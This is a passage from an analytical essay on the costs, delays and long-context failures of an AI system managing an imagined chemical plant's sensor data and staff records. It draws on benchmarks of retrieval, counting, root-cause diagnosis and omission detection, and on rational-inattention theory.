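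Other developers have dropped the surcharge. According to their price lists, Google doesn't charge a higher rate for long inputs to Gemini 4, and Anthropic charges the same rate at every length for Mythos 5.1, a model from its previous generation. This is probably partly because long inputs have become cheaper for these companies to process and partly because customers with short inputs are subsidizing those with long ones.

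Sparse attention reduces the computation by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones. The simplest version uses a sliding window, such as the last 2,048 tokens. A million-token input then needs about two billion comparisons instead of 500 billion, and the model can discard older keys and values as it goes. However, the model can't directly compare tokens that are further apart than the window. Information can still travel further through successive layers, but each layer mixes it with other information. For the plant, 2,048 tokens hold about 400 readings, which cover a small fraction of one second.

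The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced a more flexible version in 2025. A small, cheap component scores all the earlier tokens, and the main model attends only to the 2,048 that score highest. This can reach back to the beginning of the input, so the operator's note from March could be among those selected. The model has to keep the old keys and values in case it needs them, however, so this saves computation but not much memory. And if the small component gives the note a low score, the main model proceeds at that step without it. Sparse attention is therefore a kind of selection, which takes place inside the model where nobody can easily see what it left out. (Models also overlook material under full attention, which is the subject of the next section.)

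### What caching saves

Caching saves money with less of a trade-off. A manager typically asks many questions about the same background material, such as the plant's drawings, procedures and maintenance history. With caching, the developer stores the keys and values for that material after the first reading, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every question. The developer charges far less to reuse them. Reading a million cached tokens costs $0.40 with GPT-6.2 Astra, a twentieth of the full price, and $0.20 with Claude Fable 5.2, a fortieth.

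If the manager keeps 250,000 tokens of background material and asks Astra a question about it every five minutes, it asks 288 questions a day. Sending the material again with each question would cost $576 a day. Storing it in the cache costs $20 per million tokens for 12 hours, so two writes cost $10, and the cached reads add about $29, for a daily total of about $39. The answers should be just as good, because the model uses the same keys and values it would otherwise recompute.

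The saving applies only to the part of the prompt before the first change. Each token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so if a supervisor corrects an entry halfway through the maintenance history, the model has to process everything after that entry again. This gives whoever sets up the system a reason to leave the background material unchanged for as long as possible. A manager working from a cached description of the plant saves money, but its process model may be up to 12 hours old, which is fine for the drawings but dangerous for the list of valves that are out of service.

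Caching also saves almost nothing on sensor data, because the readings are new every second and the model has to process new tokens at least once at the full rate.

### Answering in time

An AI manager could read everything, reach the correct conclusion and still cause an accident by reaching it too late. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a command can be unsafe, one of which is coming too early, too late or in the wrong order. For example, an order for more cooling water may be correct but come after the reactor has burst.

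Suppose a model reads 20,000 tokens a second. The plant fills the context window in 20 seconds, and the model takes 50 seconds to read it, then might need another ten to think and write a short instruction. By then the readings are 60 to 80 seconds old.

One copy of the model also can't keep up with the sensors, which produce 50,000 tokens a second. After an hour, its backlog would take another hour and a half to read. Three copies could keep up if each read every third window or a third of the sensors, but then no copy would see everything, and somebody would have to combine their findings. Cutting the data into one-second pieces reduces the delay to less than 15 seconds but hides any trend that takes longer than a second to appear.

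Whether 80 seconds is too long depends on the hazard. Safety engineers call the interval between a failure and the harm it will cause if nothing intervenes the process safety time, and they often require a protective system to act within half of it. Suppose reactor 3 loses its cooling at 85°C, warms by two degrees a minute and runs out of control at 115°C. The process safety time is then 15 minutes, so a manager that is 80 seconds behind can still act in time, provided that its order doesn't then wait too long for an operator. If a blocked outlet can burst a pipe in five seconds, the manager is too slow, and a relief valve or an automatic shutdown has to deal with it. The scale in the cooling line builds up over weeks, so the manager could read each day's temperatures overnight and the delay would do no harm.

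Delay can also turn a sensible response into a harmful one. If the reactor is running warm, the manager orders more cooling water. For the next minute or so, it still reads temperatures from before the order took effect, so it keeps ordering more. By the time the readings fall, the reactor is far too cold, and the manager makes the same mistake in the other direction. A controller can avoid this by keeping track of its recent commands and waiting for their results, but it needs to know accurately how long the delay is. The delay grows whenever the model has more to read, so reading more can make control worse.

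Developers charge more for faster answers. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for double the price. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for its fastest service, rising to six times in March 2027. It also offers discounts of 30 per cent for answers within two hours, 40 per cent for answers within eight, and 50 per cent for batches. Reading the plant's sensors with GPT-6.2 Astra could cost from $17,280 a day in batches to $103,680 at the fastest rate. The discounted services suit slow hazards like the scale, but none of the services on offer answers within the few milliseconds that an interlock needs.

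An AI manager can therefore set the temperature limit, check that the interlock is maintained and learn from its history, but it can't replace the interlock.

### Data that disappear at the source

The plant in this example stores every reading, so the only question is whether the manager can read them all. Many real systems produce so much data that their designers discard most of it at the source.

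Particle physics is the extreme case. Inside the CMS detector at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second, and a full record of one crossing takes up around a megabyte. Nobody can move or store 40 terabytes a second, so a first stage of custom electronics, called a trigger, has about four microseconds to decide whether a crossing looks interesting. It passes on at most 100,000 crossings a second. In the collider's second run, from 2015 to 2018, a cluster of computers examined those more closely and kept about 1,000 a second, or roughly one in 40,000 of the original crossings. The data from the rest was permanently lost.

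The trigger works from a list of things that physicists have decided in advance to look for, such as an unusually energetic electron. Later reading can't find anything that isn't on the list. CMS has two partial remedies. It saves stripped-down summaries of many additional crossings, and in 2024 it added a small neural network to the first stage to pick out crossings that are unusual instead of ones that match a known pattern. That network can help with this kind of loss because it runs inside the detector and answers within microseconds, whereas a larger model at headquarters would still receive only what the trigger had kept.

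Large software services have a similar problem, and their case is closer to management. A single web search may pass through thousands of machines, and engineers who want to know why a search was slow need a trace, a record of every step. Benjamin Sigelman and colleagues at Google described the company's tracing system, Dapper, in 2010. When they traced every request on a web search cluster, the average response time rose by about 16 per cent. The slowdown was too small to measure when they traced one request in 1,024, and that became the usual rate. The limit was there because recording everything would have made the service worse for its users, and it had little to do with who would read the traces.

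Keeping one trace in 1,024 is enough to show which machines are slow on average, but it is a poor way to find rare faults. If a service handles 100 million requests a day and a fault affects one in a million, 100 requests fail, and the sample has about a 9 per cent chance of containing any of them. Some newer tools wait until a request has finished before deciding whether to keep its trace, so they can keep all the failures and a few of the rest. They catch rare faults that cause an error or a delay, but they would still discard the traces of most requests that quickly returned a wrong answer.

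The invented plant would lose data too. Factories and refineries usually store sensor readings in software called a historian, which commonly discards a new reading if it differs from the last one by less than a set amount. It then keeps only the points needed to approximate the curve with straight lines, within some tolerance. For a temperature that hardly changes, this can reduce 86,400 readings a day to a few hundred with no practical loss. If the historian kept one reading in a hundred, Fable could read all the plant's stored data for $346 a day, which makes the bandwidth argument look much better.

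But engineers choose these settings sensor by sensor, often when they install the system, and with disk space in mind. Suppose reactor 3's thermometer has a threshold of 3°C. If the temperature creeps up from 86 to 88.5°C overnight, the historian may store no new readings, and its chart will show a flat line at 86°C. (A careful engineer also sets a maximum time between stored readings, which would catch the rise.) An AI manager that read every record in the historian would be reading a summary produced by a rule that nobody had thought about for years, and would mistake it for the raw data.

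An AI manager could read the historian's settings as well as its data and ask for a smaller threshold on the sensors that matter. Storage is now cheap enough that many plants could keep every reading from ordinary thermometers. A smaller threshold would not recover readings the historian had already discarded, though.

### Falling prices and growing data

These figures may soon be out of date. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. A shorter account, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives the example of a test of PhD-level science, on which the cost of scoring 75 per cent fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. If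 the price of reading fell as fast, the cost of reading the sensor data would drop from $34,560 a day to about $2,700 next year and $200 the year after.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that costs fall five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work in which the yearly fall ranged from about threefold on one mathematics benchmark to more than 24-fold on another. Roodman and Bye also find that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls more slowly over time, from a rate of 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what people pay.

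A more specific reason to doubt that the 13-fold figure applies to reading is that the cost of answering an exam question can fall either because tokens get cheaper or because the model needs fewer of them. Developers have been working on both. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, promises better results with fewer output tokens. But a day of sensor readings is 4.3 billion input tokens however capable the model is, so the cost of reading them all falls only if input tokens get cheaper.

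Input for top models has become more expensive. GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 per million input tokens in December 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8, more than four times as much. The large price cuts have been for low-end models, such as the 80 per cent that OpenAI took off GPT-5.6 Luna in July. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs as little as five cents per million tokens if the customer accepts slower service. At that price, reading the sensor data would cost $216 a day. A company can now read everything cheaply with a weak model, but that model might miss the warm nights on reactor 3.

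Data volumes grow too, partly because reading gets cheaper. The plant's sensors each take one reading a second, but a vibration sensor on a pump may take 10,000 a second, as many as all the plant's present sensors combined. Fitting vibration sensors to 100 pumps would multiply the volume by about 100 and cancel out nearly two years of price falls at Epoch's rate. At the token rates Google Cloud gives for its live service, a microphone beside the cooling pump would produce 2.2 million tokens a day, and a camera taking one picture a second would produce 22 million. About 200 such cameras would produce as many tokens as the existing sensors.

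For a fixed set of instruments, then, price will probably stop being much of an obstacle within a few years. Computing capacity is also growing quickly, though more slowly than prices are falling. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in capacity for running AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year. But by the time a plant can afford to have an AI read all its present data, it may have installed instruments that produce a hundred times as much, and it will again have to choose what the AI reads.

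The staff's writing is cheap to read today, unlike the telemetry, because 1,000 people can type only so fast. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand sub-agents. If a thousand AI workers replaced the staff and each wrote 50 tokens a second around the clock, they would produce 4.3 billion tokens a day, the same as the plant's sensors. The written record would then cost as much to read as the telemetry.

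## What models miss in long inputs

The plant's AI manager can read every message the staff write, so the operator's note about the rough-sounding pump may well be in its context window when it approves the larger batch. A salience failure occurs when a relevant item like this note is in the model's input but has no effect on its answer. Giving the model more text to read doesn't prevent this and can make it more likely.

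Models have become very good at finding one fact in a long text, but they are much less reliable at combining hundreds of facts or noticing that one is missing.

### How a note gets diluted

Attention gives more weight to tokens with higher relevance scores, but the weights always add up to one, so each extra token takes a little weight from the others.

To turn scores into weights, the model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose that one token matters and the other n − 1 are equally irrelevant, with scores that are lower by d. The weight of the token that matters is then

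e^d / (e^d + n − 1).

If the gap d is 10, this token gets about 22,000 times as much weight as any other. Its share of the total weight is 69 per cent among 10,000 tokens, 18 per cent among 100,000, and only 2 per cent among a million, so at that length nearly all of the average comes from material unrelated to the pump. Keeping the share at 69 per cent among a million tokens would take a gap of 14.6. To hold the share constant, the gap has to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase.

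Models have several ways to widen the gap or get around it. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, and every head computes its own scores, giving the model 5,120 chances to pick up the note. One head might specialise in connecting equipment with complaints about it. An early layer can combine "pump" and "rough" into a clearer sign of a fault, which a later layer scores more highly. Training on long documents rewards larger gaps, and some developers multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the input's length. A model that reasons before it answers can also copy the note into its working, next to the decision.

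The formula also assumes, unrealistically, that all the other tokens are equally irrelevant. Most of the plant's messages, such as those about holiday rotas, would score far lower than it assumes, but operators write about pumps all the time. If 1,000 other tokens about pumps each score only 3 below the token that matters, that token gets 2 per cent of the weight, even if everything else in the window gets none. A few hundred routine remarks about pumps may therefore make the warning harder to find than a million tokens about other things would.

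### Finding a fact and using it

In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that language models used a fact well when it was at the beginning or end of a long input but often missed it in the middle, an effect they called "lost in the middle". The models they tested are long obsolete, and leading models can now usually find a single out-of-place sentence anywhere in a long text.

Length alone has also become less of a problem. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 questions about real English and Chinese documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Most models did worse on longer documents, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came top overall, scored 74.5 out of 100 on the shortest and 71.8 on the longest. A large context window doesn't guarantee good results. MiniMax-Text-01 accepts four million tokens but scored only 45 overall, behind several models with windows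 about a thirtieth of the size.

Newer models can cope with even longer inputs. The GraphWalks test gives a model a long list of connections between labelled points, and some questions ask for every point that connects directly to a given one. Missed points and wrong ones both lower the score, known as F1, which runs from 0 to 100. Agentpedia, a site for software developers, reports Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026. With a million tokens of input, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on questions about direct connections, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.3. On questions that require following the connections outwards step by step, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens but 79.4 at a million.

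An AI manager of that class could probably be trusted to list every work order that mentions a particular valve. It would still make a fair number of mistakes if it had to use a million tokens of drawings and records to trace everything that would be affected if the valve stuck. Anthropic says Fable 5, the general-use version of this model, stays focused "across millions of tokens" in long tasks. Its context window holds only one million, so it must also rely on notes or summaries in tasks of that length.

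A model can find a fact and still fail to use it properly. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested models on short problems they could mostly solve, with unrelated essays inserted between the evidence and the question. It also checked whether the models could recite both word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24 per cent lower than on the short versions.

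The researchers then tried to rule out distraction. Replacing the essays with blank space generally reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. Next, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. Masked tokens get no weight, so the dilution formula predicts no loss. But Llama's accuracy at adding up three numbers from a list of 50 still fell from 97 to 47 per cent when 30,000 masked tokens separated the numbers from the question. Only the distance between them had changed, so dilution is at most part of the explanation. Du and colleagues link the drop to position biases that models acquire in training.

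The larger commercial models in the study were much more robust. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every sum right. On school maths problems, GPT-4o lost seven points and Gemini gained six. A Claude model lost 68 points on the exam questions but no more than six on any other task, which may reflect something peculiar to that test. All these models are now old, and Du and colleagues checked recitation only for the small models, so the size of the losses is a poor predictor of how Fable 5.2 would perform.

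They also tested a remedy by having Mistral 7B, another small model, recite the evidence first and then answer from the recitation alone. On maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised its score from 36 to 67 per cent. The model could already find the facts in the long input, but it used them much better in a short prompt.

### Counting and combining

Many warnings at the plant don't appear in any single record. One night at 88 or 89°C means little, and the scale in the cooling line shows up only in a comparison of many nights. Similarly, fifteen operators might each mention a stiff valve once.

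Models are worse at grouping, counting and checking material across a long document than at looking something up in it. Chen and colleagues report that leading models averaged above 80 on retrieving passages and on putting events in order, but 57.7 on grouping and counting material from across a document. The models averaged below 49 on tasks that required keeping track of a whole text, such as finding contradictions and rule violations. A safety manager would need to do the same when going through a maintenance log.

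Part of the gap may come from scoring, because some retrieval tasks give credit for nearly right answers, while some counting tasks require an exact match. But the models also lost 7 to 11 points when a question depended on the whole document instead of one part of it.

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests counting more directly. The input is filled with short items such as text messages, headlines and app reviews, each with a date and a user number. The model has to answer questions such as how many of the messages are spam, or whether a topic became more common after a certain date. Any one item is easy to classify, but the model has to classify nearly all of them and keep count. A numerical answer earns 75 per cent of the credit if it is off by one and 24 per cent if it is off by five.

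| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 82 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 76 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 56 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 47 | 23 |

The longest of these inputs would fill about an eighth of a current context window. The plant's staff write that much in less than half an hour.

Misreading the messages explained only part of the models' errors. In an easier version of the test, Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct label beside every item, so the model only had to pick out the right ones and add them up. Scores rose by 1 to 11 points. More reasoning didn't reliably help. For GPT-5 nano, a small model, a higher reasoning setting made little difference once the input passed 64,000 tokens.

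GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 mainly because it often declined to answer. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83 per cent of the questions and got 44.5 per cent of those right, while GPT-5.2 attempted only 32 per cent and got 52.8 per cent of those right. In a plant, a refusal would be safer than a wrong number because everyone can see it, but GPT-5.2 was still wrong on nearly half of the questions it attempted. At the same length, Gemini 3 Pro used up its whole output allowance on reasoning in 45 per cent of cases and never gave an answer.

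These models are about a year old, and this weakness was shrinking quickly. At 128,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 62, partly because the newer model finished more of its answers. The newest models presumably do better. But Gemini 3 Pro still scored almost a third lower at 128,000 tokens than at 8,000, so its score on a short file would have overstated its performance on a long one.

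The other half of Oolong allows a rough comparison with people. It uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which the cast play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. Fans had counted the dice rolls and spells by hand, with several rounds of checking, and Oolong uses their counts as the correct answers. On a single episode, about 55,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 65 and GPT-5 scored 59. On three episodes, they scored 54 and 37. Patient human readers can therefore do this better than the models of 2025, but it takes them hours, and no plant has volunteers to do it for every shift log.

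The plant could avoid much of the problem by having a model label each message separately and an ordinary program count the labels. Bertsch and colleagues accept that this would work in principle for their short messages, but it would be harder with the transcripts, where one event can come up repeatedly over a long conversation. Somebody would also have to choose the categories beforehand, and the program wouldn't count stiff valves if nobody had made "stiff valve" a category.

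### Diagnosing failures from real records

Finding out why a system failed takes all of these skills at once. Software companies have good test material because their systems record a lot of data and engineers often know afterwards what went wrong.

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) is a benchmark of 335 failures in three business software systems, with over 68 gigabytes of metrics, logs and traces. Depending on the question, the model has to identify which component failed, why, when the failure began, or some combination of these. At the benchmark's release in January 2025, the best system, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 11.3 per cent of the cases fully right. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* leaderboard lists 34.9 per cent for the much newer Claude Opus 4.6.

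Another benchmark appears similarly difficult. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests how well models diagnose incidents in Kubernetes, software for running applications across many machines. In May 2026 the leading models scored below 50 per cent.

Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, looked into why models get these cases wrong. Each OpenRCA case covers half an hour, for which the telemetry comes to about two gigabytes, or several hundred full context windows. They therefore had a program pick out the unusual readings, and gave these to GPT-5.2 along with tools for searching the logs and traces. Then they varied the instructions. On one system with 78 failures, the results were as follows:

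| Instructions given to the model | Failures fully diagnosed |
|---|---|
| Five-step procedure | 14% |
| Five-step procedure and rules written by hand | 24% |
| Neither procedure nor rules | 28% |
| Five-step procedure and rules drawn from past failures | 36% |
| Rules drawn from past failures, no procedure | 42% |

The rules in the last two rows came from a sister system. A model was told the cause of each failure there, then worked backwards to the evidence and wrote down which signs would have distinguished that fault from others. On the new system, these rules raised the success rate from 14 to 36 per cent with the same telemetry. The other differences in the table are less certain because they were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

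The procedure looked sensible but seems to have done harm. One step was to favour the earliest abnormality, since a cause comes before its effects. But the first readings in a window were often already abnormal, apparently because of the previous fault. When Gopal and Krishnan deleted only that step, the typical error in the estimated start time fell from 700 seconds to 34. A chemical plant could easily make the same mistake if it told its AI manager to look for whatever went wrong first while a reactor was still recovering from an earlier fault.

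In most cases the model had relevant evidence available. On another system, with 70 failures, the faulty component had at least one unusual reading in 69 of them, and in 65 there was one within a minute of the true start. Gopal and Krishnan point out that evidence is easier to recognise once you know the answer, so this doesn't prove that anyone could have solved those cases. They asked two engineers who also knew the answers to judge, for a sample of the errors, whether the data contained the necessary signal. Each engineer agreed with the model's verdicts more often than with the other engineer's, so experts can disagree about what records show even with hindsight.

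Knowledge of the particular system seems to matter about as much as access to its records. Gopal and Krishnan cite RCAFlow, an agent that solved between 34 and 47 per cent of the cases in OpenRCA's three datasets with a knowledge base about handling faults, and 10 to 16 per cent without it. An experienced engineer already has much of that knowledge. After a week at the plant, an AI manager would have read far more of the records than the shift supervisor ever will, but it might still not know that reactor 3 always runs warm after a cleaning.

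How the records are arranged also matters. *Root Cause Analysis Method Based on Large Language Models* (2026) describes four versions of a diagnostic system. The first overflowed the model's context window and got 23.75 per cent of cases right. Selecting components with abnormal readings raised accuracy only to 28.5 per cent, because the component with the most abnormal readings is often affected by a fault elsewhere. Following the traces to see which component had called which raised accuracy to 41.75 per cent, and the final version reached 48.25 per cent.

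Models also make many mistakes when they reason about what they have read. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) ran six open models through 48,000 simulated failure scenarios and identified 16 common types of reasoning failure.

It's hard to predict from these results how well a model would do in a given plant. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) warn in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* that when a method has the best pooled score across several systems, that score doesn't show which systems it leads on. In Gopal and Krishnan's tests, the same model with the same procedure and no added rules solved 14 per cent of failures on one system and 35 per cent on another. A score of 40 per cent also doesn't show that human engineers would have done better with the same half-hour of telemetry.

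### Noticing what is missing

If the night supervisor always writes down the cooling-water flow for reactor 3 and one night it is missing from the log, the plant manager ought to ask why. The gauge may have broken, or the supervisor may have been too busy with something else.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested whether models can spot gaps under very easy conditions. They gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, and the whole input averaged only 5,000 tokens. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71 out of 100, and no model scored more than 40 on the code changes.

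When Fu and colleagues added lines instead of removing them, three of the models scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86 on the code. The researchers suggest that deletions are harder to detect because attention works by matching queries to keys, and a deleted line leaves no keys to match. When they marked each gap with the words "missing line", Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the code rose from 36 to 65.

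Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is a problem for the plant, where the supervisor's missing entry would probably be the only one that night.

An ordinary program can solve every problem in AbsenceBench by comparing the two versions line by line. A plant can also keep a list of the reports it expects each night and have a program flag any that don't arrive. An AI manager could easily write that program, and it shouldn't rely on reading to notice a missing report. But the program won't detect a report that arrives on time but leaves out the important part.

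*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied this harder case in medicine. Some doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. A second model, the judge, can then compare the notes with the transcript. The researchers made 293 pairs of notes in which one version lacked a fact from the consultation, and 202 in which one version contained an added or altered fact. They tested eight judge designs and recorded how often each scored the flawed note lower.

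The judges were right 79 to 94 per cent of the time about added or altered facts, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time about missing facts, where random guessing would score 50. When they saw only one note at a time, as they would in practice, none of the designs could flag notes with omissions without raising too many false alarms. Most of these judges ran with reasoning switched off, which is cheaper and which the researchers considered typical of commercial use. Two of the designs showed a similar gap between added or altered facts and missing ones when they used a Gemini model that did reason, although one of them became somewhat better at flagging single notes.

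Better wording and repeated votes made little difference. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped much more. This works because, like the "missing line" markers, the list gives the model something to look for. Even so, the version that caught the most omissions flagged only 36.9 per cent of the notes that had them, and it wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the complete notes.

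Human reviewers aren't reliable either. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients that contained deliberate errors. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. The task was different, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But it appears that people miss both kinds of error about equally often, while models are much better at catching factual errors than omissions. A plant that replaced its human checkers with models might catch more factual errors in its logs without catching more omissions.

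Both the list-making methods and the ordinary judges failed to catch one kind of omission. In some notes, the examination section left out a finding that the doctor's overall assessment still referred to. The judges generally accepted these notes. The equivalent in the plant would be a log that lists low water flow as the cause of the alarms but no longer includes the flow reading. March and Simon described this problem, in which a conclusion is kept but its evidence is lost, and a model checking the log would probably not flag it.

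### Deciding what matters

An AI manager that notices everything still has to decide what deserves action, and models differ widely on this. Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the same medical details by importance. The models' agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.18, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two companies that gave the same records to different models without further guidance might therefore get quite different priorities.

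A pair of models reached 0.66 with written grading criteria, though some of that gain may have come from using different models and more items in the second test. Two clinicians also applied the criteria to separate samples of findings. Their grades matched the existing ones exactly in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

Models can distinguish important facts from minor ones to some extent. The best of the eight judges preferred the complete note in 68 per cent of pairs when the missing fact was critical, and in 57 per cent when it was peripheral. That is a small difference for an AI manager to depend on, and the judge still got almost a third of the critical cases wrong.

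The AI scribes show what can happen when a model chooses what to keep. In three audits, omissions made up between 54 and 86 per cent of the scribes' errors. Fox and colleagues later audited 565 notes from three commercial products and confirmed at least one failure in 31 per cent of the notes. In the largest group of failures, the notes left out allergies and medication or recorded them wrongly. Two of the three products also described physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations, where no examination could have taken place. They had recorded what patients said about their history as the doctor's own observations.

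Doctors' own notes have the same faults. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes by clinicians with the transcripts and found at least one significant discrepancy in every note. The average was about 11 per note in one collection and seven in the other. More than half of the discrepancies in the first collection were missing facts. In others, the doctor expressed doubt to the patient but left it out of the note, so "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise) became a definite diagnosis. These figures don't show that the AI scribes are more accurate than doctors, because the standard for the doctors' notes was stricter and a good doctor leaves some things out on purpose. But an AI manager that overlooks or exaggerates a detail should be compared with people, who make the same mistakes.

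The chemical plant could write its own criteria, such as treating any unusual noise from a cooling pump as serious. Its AI manager would then be less likely to overlook the operator's note, and a different model would probably judge the note the same way. But the note's importance depends on what the manager is deciding. A rough-sounding pump can wait until Monday if reactor 3 is idle, but not if the manager is about to approve a larger batch. Whoever writes the criteria has to foresee such combinations.

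## The summaries AI managers make for themselves

The chemical plant's sensors produce enough data to fill about 4,300 context windows a day, and the AI manager can draw on only one window for any one answer. It could have a copy of itself read each of the others, but the copies would have to pass on far less than they read, so the manager still has to condense its records. Patel conceded this when he imagined a chief executive that receives summaries from its copies. Unlike the designers of a monthly report, though, the manager can condense its records differently for every decision.

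### Choosing what to notice

The economist Christopher Sims developed a theory of how to make this choice well, called rational inattention. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, like an internet connection. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, give the standard version. Let x be the state of the world and y the manager's action. The manager chooses how closely its actions will follow the state, so as to maximise

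E[U(y, x)] − λ × I(y; x).

The first term is the expected payoff. I(y; x) is the mutual information between action and state, which measures how much the manager has taken in. λ is the penalty per bit, which accounts for the resources needed to process information that is already available.

In the earlier choice about reactor 3, a larger batch earns $10,000 on a clear night and loses $50,000 on the one night in ten when the line is scaled. If a bit costs $10,000, the optimal probability of an action in a given state is proportional to the action's overall frequency times 2^(U/λ), where U is the payoff and λ is the cost of a bit. Skipping the batch pays nothing, so its weight stays the same. The weight on running the batch doubles on clear nights, because 10,000/10,000 is 1, and falls to 1/32 of its value on scaled nights, because −50,000/10,000 is −5.

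These weights are consistent only with running the batch on 83 per cent of nights overall, which means 91 per cent of clear nights and 13 per cent of scaled ones. This manager takes in 0.20 bits of information a night and makes $5,500 after paying for them. It would make $4,000 by looking at nothing and $4,300 by finding out the line's condition for certain every night, so at this price it does better to accept some mistakes.

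As the price of information falls, the manager's actions follow the state more closely, which is the bandwidth argument in another form. Above about $37,500 a bit, the manager does best to look at nothing. Maćkowiak and colleagues explain that someone following many variables often does best to track a combination of them, as an investor might follow an index instead of every share. So a manager free to read anything might well create its own summary measures.

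Rare events are a problem even for a perfectly rational manager. If scale built up on one night in 1,000, the manager paying $10,000 a bit should ignore the cooling line. It should start looking again if the possible loss rose to $100,000. These calculations depend on what the manager believes beforehand. If it wrongly believes that scale builds up on only one night in 1,000, it won't look, so it won't find out that it is wrong.

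Cheaper reading also lowers only the cost of processing information. *Rational Inattention* (Sims, 2006) distinguishes this from the cost of the "wiring" that delivers information and the cost of investigation. The cost of an investigation has little to do with how much information it yields, since a clinical trial and a look outside to see if it's raining can each yield one bit. An AI manager can process a temperature record for a few dollars, but opening the cooling line to inspect it might stop production for a day.

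AI systems condense long records by searching them for relevant passages, querying them with code, splitting the reading among sub-agents, or replacing older material with a summary. Each method discards different information, and many systems combine them.

### Searching for relevant passages

A typical search system cuts the records into short chunks and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question and returns the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. The manager never sees chunks that don't resemble the question. If it asks whether reactor 3 can take a larger batch, the search will probably return batch records and temperature limits. An operator's note that a pump sounds rough might rank 200th, especially if it doesn't mention the reactor.

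*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared searching a book with reading all of it, testing 12 models on 1,124 questions about 103 novels. The novels averaged over 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese. In the simplest method, one search returned three chunks of 512 tokens each, less than one per cent of a typical book. With this method, all the models scored between 43 and 53 per cent, which suggests that the search limited the better models.

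Letting the models search up to eight times, with a new query each time, raised the average from 48 to 56 per cent. At least one model could now answer 73 per cent of the questions that none could answer after a single search. But models that were often wrong when they did answer tended to gain less from searching repeatedly, apparently because they stopped too early.

When a book fitted in a model's context window, reading it in full worked better still, beating repeated searches by an average of 4.4 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 80 per cent of the questions from the full text, 61 per cent with repeated searches and 50 per cent with a single search. GPT-4.1 mini had room for the books but gained nothing from reading them in full.

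The test used models from mid-2025, but the result supports direct reading where it is possible. The test may even understate the advantage, because its questions came from encyclopedia articles about the novels and mostly concern events important enough for a plot summary. In operational data, a stray remark about a pump is harder to search for because nobody knows yet that it matters.

### Querying the data with code

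With numerical records, the manager can write a program such as the one that totals reactor 3's hours above 88°C. The program's answer is exact, but the manager won't learn anything the program didn't calculate. For example, it won't learn that the thermometer gave the same reading for six hours, which might mean the thermometer had failed.

Programs also help agents look through everything they are supposed to. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gave agents 15 kinds of office task, such as compiling an exam timetable from course pages and emails. It kept each task the same while increasing the material to look through from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96 to 15 per cent and GPT-5.2's from 72 to 21. Claude's context window held only 200,000 tokens, which explains some of its drop. But most of the agents also stopped increasing the amount they read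 when the material exceeded about 96,000 tokens.

One agent had to find all the products in an online shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no match and reported that there were none, although the shop had more than 200 products. Another agent correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46, an error that could easily matter in a chemical plant.

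Zeng and colleagues then tried several remedies with 128,000 tokens of material. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

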